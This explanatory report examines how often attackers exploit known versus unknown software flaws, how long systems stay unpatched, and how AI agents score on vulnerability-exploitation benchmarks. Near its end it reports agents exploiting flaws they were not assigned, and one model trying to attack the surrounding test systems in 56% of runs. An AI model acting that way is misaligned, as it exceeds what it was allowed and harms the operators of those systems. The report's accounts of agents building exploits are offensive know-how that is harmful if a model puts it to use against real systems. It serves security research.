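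VulnCheck's data come much closer to GTIG's if we leave out the old flaws. Excluding flaws first exploited more than a year after publication raises the share exploited by publication day from 23% to 33%. Excluding those first exploited more than a month after publication raises it to 61%, almost exactly GTIG's proportion. GTIG's window is eight months long, so the fairest figure to compare with GTIG's is between 33% and 61%, and age can't explain the whole gap.

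Other sources fit the same pattern. Robinson (2025), in *Time to next exploit*, found that between January and May 2025 an exploited vulnerability was published every two days and an exploited zero-day every three, so about two thirds were zero-days. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, reports that VulnDB, a commercial database he works on, held 6,810 exploited vulnerabilities of all ages in March 2026, including 1,533 zero-days.

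| Source | Which flaws | Exploited before the patch or by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker Rolfe, on Mandiant's data | Exploited flaws of 2023 | 70% |
| Robinson | Published January to May 2025 | about 67% |
| Mascellino, on GTIG's data | Disclosed and exploited January to August 2026 | about 61% |
| VulnCheck | Added January to June 2026, any age | 23% |
| Jericho, on VulnDB | All entries to March 2026 | 23% |
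| Heaton, on CISA's list | 1,732 entries, any age | 13%, by listing date |

These sources define zero-days somewhat differently, so gaps of a few percentage points aren't meaningful. But the difference between roughly two thirds and roughly a quarter is large. Zero-days tend to outnumber known flaws among this year's flaws that attackers have used so far, but known flaws tend to outnumber zero-days when the count includes older flaws that attackers started using this year.

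The count that includes vulnerabilities of every age is more relevant to the question about agents, because an agent that has broken into a network will try whatever works on the machines it finds there, whether the flaw was disclosed in 2019 or 2026.

### The Zero Day Clock

A chart that circulated in the news in 2026 shows the time to exploit falling from years to hours. It comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website made by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Resilient Cyber reported that the site drew on 3,515 pairs of CVEs and exploits at launch. The Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives a median time to exploit of 771 days for vulnerabilities numbered in 2018, 68 days for 2021, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025. The share exploited by the day of disclosure rises from 19% for 2018 to 54% for 2025 and 68% for 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 44 vulnerabilities.

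Much of that collapse would appear even if attackers never got faster. If every year produced 100 flaws that attackers eventually exploit, 40 within a week and 60 after three years, someone looking back in May 2026 would see all 100 flaws from 2018, with a median delay of three years. For 2025, they would see only the 40 quick ones, with a median under a week, because the other 60 would not have been exploited yet. The Clock's table dates from an audit in May 2026, so it could not include a delay of more than about four months for a flaw disclosed that year, or a delay of 771 days for one disclosed in 2025.

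Jericho, whose database competes with the Clock's free sources, had other complaints in March. The site defined time-to-exploit inconsistently, as the time to confirmed exploitation in one place and the time until an exploit becomes available in another. Few people kept lists of exploited vulnerabilities in 2018, so the early data are thin. The date of a CVE entry is also often not the date of disclosure, which can make an n-day look like a zero-day. He noted that the Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB listed 89. He has a commercial interest in pointing this out, but a more than threefold gap in such a basic count is a reason to be cautious about quoting either number.

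The method also makes zero-days look less serious, because it discards any flaw exploited more than 180 days before disclosure. The stated reason is that such values come from CVE numbers issued long after the event, which is surely true of some. But attackers had used the zero-days in Bilge and Dumitraş's study for longer than that on average, so the rule probably excludes some of the worst cases. An early version of the Zero Day Clock also set every negative value to zero when calculating medians.

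Counting same-day exploitation as a zero-day, by contrast, can overstate the number of zero-days. Attackers can use a patch published in the morning to build an exploit by the evening, but they are still attacking a known flaw. In Heaton's breakdown of CISA's list, 72 of the 1,732 entries appeared on the list before publication and another 159 appeared on the same day, so including the same-day entries raises the count from 72 to 231.

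The Zero Day Clock had changed a good deal by September 2026. It now warns that its catalogue dates show when a list first included a flaw, "not when exploitation began". One of its charts also compares every year's flaws over their first 90 days, which removes the bias caused by recent flaws having had less time to be exploited. But the old numbers still circulate. Tom's Hardware reported that the mean time between discovery and exploitation had dropped from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The Clock measures from disclosure, however, and nobody knows when most of these flaws were first discovered.

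### Where the other speed figures come from

Another popular claim, from the security company Flashpoint, which sells VulnDB, is that the average time to exploit fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. Black Hat MEA's *From 745 days to 44* lists the averages in between as 518, 405, 296 and 115 days. If Flashpoint groups flaws by their year of disclosure, these averages have the same problem as the Clock's, because recent flaws that will take a long time to be exploited aren't counted yet. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* also puts n-days at over 80% of the exploited vulnerabilities it tracked over the past four years, which is close to the share in VulnDB as a whole and in VulnCheck's list.

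Reposts often attribute these numbers to Mandiant. Claw Times puts the 44 days under a heading about M-Trends 2026. AlgeriaTech says the Mandiant report found a fall from over 700 days to a mean of 44, then contradicts this a few lines later by saying the report found a negative mean. Mandiant's figure is minus 7 days, and the others match Flashpoint's.

AlgeriaTech also states that attackers exploit 28.3% of all disclosed CVEs within 24 hours. This can't be right, because GTIG saw exploitation of only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The 28.3% looks like a share of *exploited* vulnerabilities rather than all disclosed ones, similar to VulnCheck's 28.9% for 2025. A security team that believed AlgeriaTech's claim would expect thousands of new attacks a month.

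VulnCheck's figures can mislead when someone reposts only one year's worth. RootShell's *Zero-Day Exploit Surge* (2026), a January summary of an earlier VulnCheck report, presented the rise in the zero-day share from 23.6% in 2024 to almost 29% in 2025 as a disturbing trend. Six months later the share was back at its 2024 level. Three readings, one of them covering only half a year, are too few to establish a decline either.

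### Who was watching

Each of these organisations sees only some attacks, and which ones it sees depends on its business. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers its investigations of targeted attacks. Organisations tend to call in Mandiant after serious incidents, so its cases lean towards capable attackers, who are the most likely to have zero-days. The three vulnerabilities it met most often in 2025 were all zero-days in enterprise server software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Attackers used exploits to get in in 32% of the intrusions where Mandiant could identify the method of entry, so even in this sample most intrusions began another way.

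VulnCheck's data also show a higher share of zero-days when limited to serious cases. According to an article reposted on longform.social, the company found that attackers exploited more than half of 39 ransomware-linked vulnerabilities as zero-days in 2025, about twice the rate in its full list.

The whole list is heavily skewed towards websites. Content management systems, the software behind many of them, account for a third of the 2026 additions, and many of those entries are for WordPress plugins. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that track WordPress flaws, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 vulnerabilities, while CISA was first for 19. The list counts each flaw once, so a flaw in an obscure plugin counts as much as one in Microsoft SharePoint.

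A third source of evidence is decoys, which are machines that researchers put online to attract attacks. VulnCheck's decoys are real vulnerable hosts, and they recorded attacks on 61 of the 495. The Zero Day Clock uses data from the Shadowserver Foundation's decoys, which have recorded attempts against a quarter of all listed vulnerabilities. That share is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems and zero for those in Apple products. Decoys are good at detecting attackers who try every address on the internet, but they will hardly ever detect a spy with an expensive iPhone exploit, who has no reason to use it on an unknown server.

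Sources that cover serious intrusions record more zero-days, while those that cover mass scanning record more n-days. Agents could change this division by giving careless mass attackers the sort of exploits that only careful attackers used to have. The records up to mid-2026 don't show this happening on a large scale.

### Has exploitation sped up in 2026?

The evidence for a recent acceleration is mixed. VulnCheck found that roughly 200 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 reached its list within 31 days, about the same as the 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. It added 10% more vulnerabilities to its list than in the previous six months, while new CVE entries rose by 45%. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, concludes that AI's impact on vulnerabilities has been "real but modest". GTIG's figures show a sharper change, with n-days more than doubling.

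The difference may be partly due to timing, as Garrity's data stop in June and GTIG's include two more months. The mix of software may also contribute, because a wave of attacks on major business software would be easy to see in GTIG's 141 cases but hard to see in VulnCheck's data, which include many plugins. Neither count can show how much of any change is due to AI.

In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced a new disclosure policy for Google's Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*. She calls the assumption that attackers exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is released "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". She argues that the 30 days the team used to allow for installing a patch no longer protect anyone, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately.

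This is consistent with VulnCheck's median of 80 days. Silvanovich is describing what an attacker with a good model can do to a flaw worth attacking, while the median reflects when someone first noticed an attack on a typical listed flaw, which attackers may have ignored for months. Vendors have to plan for the fast attacker. But slower attacks also do harm, and 304 of VulnCheck's 495 vulnerabilities had no evidence of exploitation until more than a month after publication. For most of those, installing the patch within a month would have been fast enough.

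### After the first attack

All of these records concern a flaw's first known exploitation and contain almost no information on the number of victims. A flaw first exploited before its patch therefore counts as a zero-day even if most of its victims were attacked after the patch.

Two of Mandiant's three most exploited vulnerabilities were attacked both before and after they were patched. At least two groups used the SharePoint flaw before Microsoft's patch, and three more used it afterwards. Several groups exploited the SAP flaw as a zero-day, and several suspected Chinese espionage groups exploited it after the patch came out in April 2025. Any yearly tally would count both flaws as zero-days, even though customers who patched late were also exposed to new attackers. Help Net Security's account reports the number of groups but not the number of victims in either period, so we can't say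 whether the attacks before or after the patches did more damage.

The decoys do record repeated attempts. In the first week of September 2026, the vulnerabilities labelled on the Zero Day Clock's chart of scanning activity included a PHPUnit flaw from 2017, a Fortinet flaw from 2018 and a Citrix flaw from 2019. Attackers were still looking for machines that had gone unpatched for more than six years, though scanning takes little effort and an attempt on a decoy isn't a successful break-in.

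## How long systems stay unpatched

Attackers still scan for flaws from 2017, presumably because some machines still have them. Exploitation records can't show how many do, because they count flaws rather than machines. The best data on machines come from companies that sell vulnerability scanners, which repeatedly check customers' computers and record when each flaw disappears.

### Half-lives and long tails

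Suppose 1,000 servers run Quayside, the invented file-sharing product, on the day its patch comes out, and owners patch half of the remaining unpatched servers in any 30-day period. The half-life is then 30 days, and the share still unpatched after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/30). That leaves 851 servers unpatched after a week, 500 after 30 days and 125 after 90. A plot of these numbers is called a survival curve, a term from medicine, where the curve shows how many patients are still alive over time after a diagnosis.

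The curve also shows why an attacker's speed matters. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited came out. At that point, about 256 of the 1,000 servers would still be unpatched. An attacker who was ready after a week would find more than three times as many.

Real curves flatten out more than this one, because some owners are much slower than others. Say that 800 of the servers belong to companies with a half-life of 10 days and the other 200 to companies with a half-life of 200 days:

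| Days after the patch | Open, if all owners have a 30-day half-life | Open, with fast and slow owners |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 851 | 688 |
| 30 | 500 | 280 |
| 90 | 125 | 148 |
| 365 | 0 | 56 |

The mixed group is well ahead on patching after one month but behind after three. By then, the slow companies own 146 of the 148 servers still unpatched, so we would learn very little about them from a single half-life measured in the first few weeks.

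### A billion scanner records

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) has the most detailed real-world curve of how long flaws stay unpatched. The company analysed about a billion records over four years, each year running from November to October. Each record, or instance, is one flaw from CISA's KEV list on one machine. The half-lives in the last column are calculated from Qualys' percentages.

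| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2023–24 | Still open, 2024–25 | Half-life since the previous row, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 317 days |

In the last 12 weeks of the 2024–25 curve, the share of instances still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%. At that rate, fixing half of the remainder would take roughly two years. That 9% is about 47 million instances. Attackers are known to use these flaws, and the owners' own scanners have found them, so ordinary flaws probably stay open longer.

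Leaving out the flaws that nobody fixes makes patching look faster than it is. Among instances that customers eventually closed, the median took 13 days from CISA's listing, but customers took about 17 days to close half of all instances. The bias is larger for instances that stay open longer. Qualys gives the share still open after 90 days in 2025 as 21% in one part of the report and 12% in another. It says the two sets of figures may differ slightly because one uses calendar years, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. A likelier reason is that the 12% covers only instances that customers eventually closed. Including the 9% that they never closed brings it to about 20%.

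Other gaps in the data are harder to correct. Servers that nobody scans are missing, as are small businesses that have never bought a scanner. Qualys also excluded records marked as ignored, which probably removes some flaws that owners had decided not to fix. These omissions should make the true tail of long-unpatched flaws longer than the measured one. However, Qualys sells software that automates patching, so it has a commercial interest in showing that manual patching fails.

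The measured delay also depends on when the count starts. Telecompetitor, a telecoms news site, reported that organisations in an earlier Verizon study took 55 days to fix half of their critical vulnerabilities. Those 55 days were counted from when patches became available, which may be weeks before CISA lists a flaw.

Patching clearly got worse between 2023–24 and 2024–25, but the reason is less clear. Writing for Qualys, Abbasi argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that defenders worked as fast as ever but were overwhelmed by volume. Instances of listed flaws rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million, while the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. Qualys also reports that the average fell from 32.0 days to 23.6. But the median and the average cover only the instances that customers closed. If the hardest cases stay open, leaving them out lowers the average even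 if nobody has become faster. The growth in volume is real, but the evidence that defenders kept up their speed is weaker.

### What Verizon's 43 days measures

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is the most quoted study of the subject. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches that took place in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Its data comes from Qualys and many other contributors, including police forces, law firms, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins.

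In Verizon's data, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, more than by any other method, while credential abuse fell to 13%. The figures cover 19,905 breaches and leave out those caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. In Rapid7's investigations, valid accounts were the most common way in, so the ranking depends on the sample. Verizon's summary doesn't divide the 31% between zero-days and flaws that already had a patch, so missing patches can have been the way in for at most 31% of these breaches, and the real share must be lower.

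According to CyberScoop, the patching figures come from a different sample, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 these organisations fully remediated only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. Full resolution took a median of 43 days, up from 32.

Organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws while Qualys' customers closed 91% of instances, probably because a flaw counts as fully fixed only when none of an organisation's machines still has it. That is the natural reading of "fully remediated", which the summary doesn't define. If a company has 14 machines with the same flaw, and each independently has a 91% chance of being patched, the company will patch all 14 only about 27% of the time. Similarly, 43 days is probably how long it takes to patch the last machine, and 9 days how long it takes to patch a typical one. The stricter measure is closer to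 what matters to an intruder, who may need only one unpatched server to get in.

The medians of 32 and 43 days may not be directly comparable. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, covered the previous year's report and linked the 32 days to flaws in network edge devices, of which organisations had fully fixed 54%. The 43 days may cover every kind of product on CISA's list. The decline in patching is still credible, because Qualys' curve is higher at every point than it was a year earlier.

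### Laptops, servers and network equipment

Laptops and desktops get patched fastest, according to Qualys, which studied 52 well-known exploited vulnerabilities. For those affecting laptops and desktops, the median time to patch was under 14 days, even when a flaw had more than 12 million instances. This is less favorable than the claim sometimes made that most managed Windows computers update within about a week. Companies can usually send an update to all their laptops and desktops from one place, and restarting a laptop inconveniences only one person.

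Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, took longer to patch. According to Qualys, 79% of affected machines were still vulnerable a week after disclosure and 57% after two weeks. Qualys counted from disclosure, so users may have spent some of that time waiting for Microsoft to release a patch.

Servers and network equipment are much slower:

| Flaw | Median days to fix |
|---|---|
| Laptop and desktop flaws | under 14 |
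| Veeam backup software | 116 |
| Oracle WebLogic, which runs business applications | 125 |
| F5 equipment that manages network traffic | 231 |
| Cisco IOS XE, the software on many routers and switches | 232 |

Qualys chose the 52 flaws because it had full exploitation histories for them, and it says they may be more prominent than typical flaws. But the difference between two weeks and seven months is too large for the selection to explain.

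Edge devices such as firewalls and VPN gateways are especially exposed because anyone on the internet can reach them. Tenable (2025), another scanner company, reported that edge devices and VPNs accounted for 22% of breaches through vulnerabilities in Verizon's 2025 report, up from 3% the year before. Patching for the 17 edge-device flaws it studied often lagged by months. Faster patching would have helped only partly, though, because attackers had exploited most of the edge-device flaws in Qualys' set before they were disclosed. They were using the Cisco flaw 30 days before disclosure. Half of the fixes then took more than seven months, so the flaw was dangerous for much longer as an n-day than as a zero-day.

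Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports worse patching than Qualys does. In nearly all of its product categories, owners had left more than half of the affected machines unfixed, and development tools were the worst. The two companies probably disagree because they average differently. In a count of instances, a Windows flaw on 12 million laptops outweighs everything else, whereas an average for each category gives development tools as much weight as widely used products that owners patch quickly.

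These curves don't describe unsupported equipment. It has no patch to install, so the share still vulnerable stays at 100% until owners start replacing the devices. Companies that scan corporate networks are also unlikely to have records of home or small-office routers.

### Why patches wait

Before a hospital patches a Quayside server, someone has to check that the new version still works with the hospital's other systems and find an hour when doctors can do without the server. Many organisations allow changes only at set times, so missing one slot can delay a patch by weeks. IT departments also have reason to be cautious, because staff will notice within minutes if an update breaks something, but nobody notices an attack that a patch prevented.

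Qualys attributes long patching delays to forgotten servers, laptops that seldom connect to the office, equipment that employees set up without telling the IT department, old systems, and disputes over who is responsible. An average fix time far above the median is a sign of such delays. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a popular toolkit for building business software, the median was 49 days and the average was 266.

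Farquhar (2026) writes in *Why Johnny Can't Patch* that the person responsible for patching sometimes isn't allowed to do it and sometimes doesn't want to. He has spent almost 25 years finding and fixing vulnerabilities in corporate networks, including four years of doing nothing but patching for the US Air Force. He was writing in November 2026, after serious flaws in PHP (twice), Nginx, Ruby and Java within about a month had strained the industry.

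Verizon's explanation, quoted by CyberScoop, is that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time". The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to deal with, up from 11 a year earlier, according to CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The workload has grown since. Schneier relays that Microsoft fixed a record 570 or so vulnerabilities in July 2026, about 620 in August and roughly 972 in September. These numbers overstate the extra work, because one monthly Windows update can fix hundreds of flaws. An IT department probably has more trouble with five urgent flaws in five separate products, each with its own tests and owner, than with 500 in Windows.

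Suppliers add delays that the customer can't control. Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, a category that includes flaws in vendors' products as well as break-ins at business partners. It also measured how quickly other organisations fixed weaknesses in their cloud accounts, which they could do without waiting for a patch. Only 23% had fully dealt with missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication. Half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions remained after almost eight months, a longer half-life than for most of the software flaws above.

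### Opportunity and use

Of the 52 flaws that Qualys studied, attackers exploited 26 before disclosure, three on the day of disclosure, and 23 later. In about 17 of those 23, the average organisation took longer to patch the flaw than the first attacker took to exploit it. For example, attackers began using the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, while the average fix took 242 days.

Follina, a well-known zero-day, allows a more direct comparison of exposure before and after disclosure. Qualys multiplied the number of affected machines at a typical organisation, about 400, by the days each one stayed vulnerable. This gave about 12,000 machine-days for the 30 days before disclosure and about 20,800 for the period afterwards, so nearly two thirds of the exposure came after the flaw was public. According to Qualys, the attackers were spies with selected targets before disclosure, and ransomware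 groups and other criminals later on.

A machine-day of exposure doesn't mean that the machine was attacked. Many unpatched machines sit behind a firewall that blocks outsiders, or run the flawed software with the vulnerable feature switched off. The first attack on a flaw may also hit one company while thousands of others still have months to patch it. To know who exploits these flaws, we would need records of actual intrusions.

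These figures are even weaker evidence about agents. Verizon's incidents ended in October 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Machines were already going unpatched for long periods before agents could make much use of them.

Verizon's most relevant data on AI is about malware, the harmful programs that attackers run once they have access. Most of the AI-assisted malware it saw used well-known techniques, and under 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example. This fits the idea that attackers use AI to do familiar things faster, but it doesn't show which vulnerabilities they choose or whether they need one.

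## How agents perform on known and unknown vulnerabilities in tests

The idea that AI agents depend on known vulnerabilities comes in large part from one small experiment. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent running on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them when it was given their CVE descriptions and 7% when it wasn't. The nine other models they tested exploited none, even with the descriptions.

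Those percentages represent 13 flaws and one flaw. With a sample this small, a 95% confidence interval around the 7% runs from about 0.2% to 32%. The 87% also comes from a lenient measure, which counts a flaw as exploited if any of five tries worked. A single try worked 40% of the time. Most of the flaws were in web applications, because the researchers needed open-source software they could rebuild in a laboratory.

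Other people had already found and published all 15 flaws, four of them before GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent could search the web. The researchers had also pointed it at programs that they knew were flawed. The 7% therefore doesn't measure GPT-4's success rate with zero-days. Without the descriptions, the agent correctly identified five of the flaws but exploited only one of those five, so the drop from 87% to 7% probably reflects the loss of help with exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

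### Four tasks that benchmarks mix up

Researchers could test an agent on Quayside, the invented file-sharing server, in several ways. They could give it the old version and the public notice describing the flaw, and ask it to reproduce the problem. They could give it the patch and ask for an exploit. They could give it the old version without telling it about the flaw they know is there. Or they could give it today's version, which has no known flaws, and see what it finds.

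An agent can find a real zero-day only by searching a program's current version. This is also the only task without a proper success rate, because when an agent finds nothing, it may have missed a flaw or the program may have none. The other three tasks are easier to score, so most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use them. Tasks also differ in whether the agent has to crash the program or produce a working exploit.

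*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long, and the program's code, typically nearly 400,000 lines. It has to crash the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. The best model tested in the paper scored 22%. By June 2026 a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had reached 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the agent starts with a description and a working crash, and has to go further by taking control of the target. The test's 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, the engine that runs websites' JavaScript code in Chrome.

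*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, 100 Linux kernel patches from a Google reward programme for working exploits and asked it to crash a kernel that lacked each patch. The model succeeded for 56 of the patches in a single run, at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per patch, including failures. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, gives agents the patches for 41 flaws in V8 and measures how close they get to full control.

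For 344 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) withholds the description of each flaw but gives the agent the source files to examine, the type of flaw to look for and the kind of error to expect, which saves a lot of searching. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives no such hints. The agent gets an old program, 90 minutes and $10 in model fees, and must find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Lee and colleagues list ZeroDayBench among the benchmarks made from existing CVE entries, so despite its name it belongs with the tests on known flaws whose descriptions are withheld.

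CVE-Bench, which has 40 flaws from 26 projects, is harder to classify. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0*, a page that collects scores, lists 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The page categorizes the benchmark as a test of repairing flaws, but Shi and colleagues describe it as a test of finding and triggering them. The page also omits how much information the agent had about each flaw, so little can be concluded from the score.

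Fewer tests have agents search current software for vulnerabilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, covers 226 challenges on real, up-to-date software and hardware with no planted flaws. An agent can solve some of them with a known vulnerability, so this isn't purely a test of finding unknown ones either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's other results come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which tabulates OpenAI's published scores.

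| What the agent gets | Benchmark | What counts as success | Score and model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | CyberGym | Crash from that flaw | 85.6%, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Neowin |
| Description and a crash | ExploitGym | Working exploit | 42.4%, GPT-6 Astra | noze |
| Patch | Patch-to-PoC | Kernel crash | 56%, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Pu and colleagues |
| Patch | ExploitBench | Steps up to full control | 100%, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
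| Hints only | SEC-bench Pro | Crash from that flaw | 85.4%, GPT-6 Astra | noze |
| Old program only | CyberGym-E2E | Crash from any flaw | 67.9%, GPT-5.4 | Shi and colleagues |
| Old program only | CyberGym-E2E | Intended flaw found and repaired | 22.2%, GPT-5.4 | Shi and colleagues |
| Current system | FrontierCyber | Set security goal reached | 38%, GPT-6 Astra | Irregular |

The rows differ in model, budget and difficulty, so their scores can't be ranked. But Neowin reports three scores for the same model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% when it had a description of the flaw and only had to cause a crash, and 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, where it got hints instead of a description. On ExploitGym, where it was given both the description and the crash but had to produce an exploit, it scored 39.5%. Although the three benchmarks use different flaws, turning a crash into an exploit seems to have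 become a bigger obstacle than working without a description.

### Anthropic's 39 patches

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues published a detailed test of agents on n-days. The Firefox half covers 18 patches for SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the model received Mozilla's severity rating, copies of the engine from before and after the fix, and the public code change without the test that Mozilla's developers had written for it. The model had no internet access and couldn't see the confidential bug reports.

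Windows is harder because its source code is secret. The team chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. The model got the compiled programs from before and after each patch, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public advisory. An attacker could have had all of this on the day the patch came out. Each model got three tries per patch, with these results for the two strongest:

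| | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, proofs of concept | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview, complete exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8, proofs of concept | 11 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8, complete exploits | 2 | 0 |

Anthropic's weaker models were reasonably good at causing crashes but rarely completed exploits. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each triggered 13 of the Windows flaws. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 completed one exploit each on Firefox, and only Mythos Preview completed any on Windows. Opus 4.8 built most of the necessary pieces in several attempts but couldn't combine them.

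Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox proof of concept in about 12 minutes and its first exploit in just under an hour. It finished 13 of the 14 proofs of concept within 40 minutes, all 14 within about three hours, and all eight exploits within roughly 12 hours. On Windows, its first proof of concept took 31 minutes, and all 18 were ready within six hours, not counting about two hours of preparing files. The team plotted the fastest successful try for each patch, so these times apply to an attacker who works on every patch at once, and they exclude time spent on failed tries.

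The 18 Windows proofs of concept cost about $2,200 in model fees, or roughly $120 each. The eight exploits cost $15,700. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and turned one of the "unlikely" flaws into a complete exploit.

The team switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models for these tests, so a criminal with an ordinary subscription would probably get less out of the models. Mythos Preview wasn't on general sale.

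Both halves of the study tested real parts of an attack, but neither amounts to a break-in from outside. The Windows flaws give more privileges to someone who can already run programs on the machine, so the exploits would be useful to an intruder who had logged in with a stolen password. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser and its protections. The study included no edge devices such as firewalls or VPN gateways.

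### Searching where nobody knows of a flaw

Agents could already find some zero-days in 2025. Wang and colleagues had two OpenAI models search for flaws in the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, which contained 1,748 programs. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed seven previously unknown flaws. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes and found 22 unknown flaws, about one for every 80 programs. That rate is low, but Google's automated testing service was already searching these projects continuously for the same kind of flaw.

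When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, which suggested a leap in capability. Some people doubted this. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, part of the disagreement arose because sceptics were discussing an earlier version of the model. Assessments changed after testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, benchmarked the April version. Strong models also scored so close to the maximum on several older tests that those tests couldn't show much difference between them.

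Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code, a narrower claim than a jump in discovering them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks concerned them most. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model they ran did so with any of the flaws, though another had done so with two when it had special software around it.

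One of their tests did require the models to find flaws themselves. It used 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, which real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The models had to find the flaw in each contract and use it to steal the money in a simulation. With eight tries per contract, only Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12. But it had advance notice that each contract contained a flaw that allowed theft, and smart contracts tend to be far shorter than a browser's code.

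By September 2026 the evidence was stronger. In Irregular's tests on current systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. Its success rate was 63% on the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy, 39% on the hard ones and zero on the hardest group, which Irregular calls Elite.

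Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. OpenAI reports that Astra broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system using flaws that Astra had discovered. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the two companies may have tested different targets. OpenAI describes its assessments as "expert-led", which leaves open how much the experts helped. If they chose where the model should look, they gave it some of the information it could have gotten from a patch, which reveals where a flaw is.

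Newer Anthropic models are probably at least as capable as Mythos Preview, but the company has published less evidence on this question. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 meets or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests, but this result doesn't distinguish known vulnerabilities from unknown ones.

Agents tested on known vulnerabilities also sometimes find and use other flaws, including unknown ones, without being asked. In the ExploitGym runs that Cheng and colleagues report, Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw from the assigned one. The software was old, so somebody may well have found and fixed those other flaws since. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could exploit 20 recently published V8 flaws, the model discovered two zero-days and used them as part of an attack. OpenAI also built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym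 tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding test systems instead of the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

### What a patch is worth to an agent

In 2024, Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4 succeeded about 13 times as often when given a description of the flaw, in a test of 15 flaws. In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison with GPT-4.1 on a hundred times as many flaws. It reproduced 9.4% with a description and 3.5% without, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. The tests are too different for the smaller ratio to show progress, but GPT-4's extreme dependence on descriptions doesn't seem to hold for agents in general.

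No pair of figures for 2026 is as directly comparable. GPT-5.5 reproduced 81.8% of the described flaws in CyberGym, according to Neowin. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, found and repaired the intended flaw in 22.2% of the tasks that Shi and colleagues set without a description. Although the second test also required a repair, a description still seems to help an agent a great deal when it must find one particular flaw.

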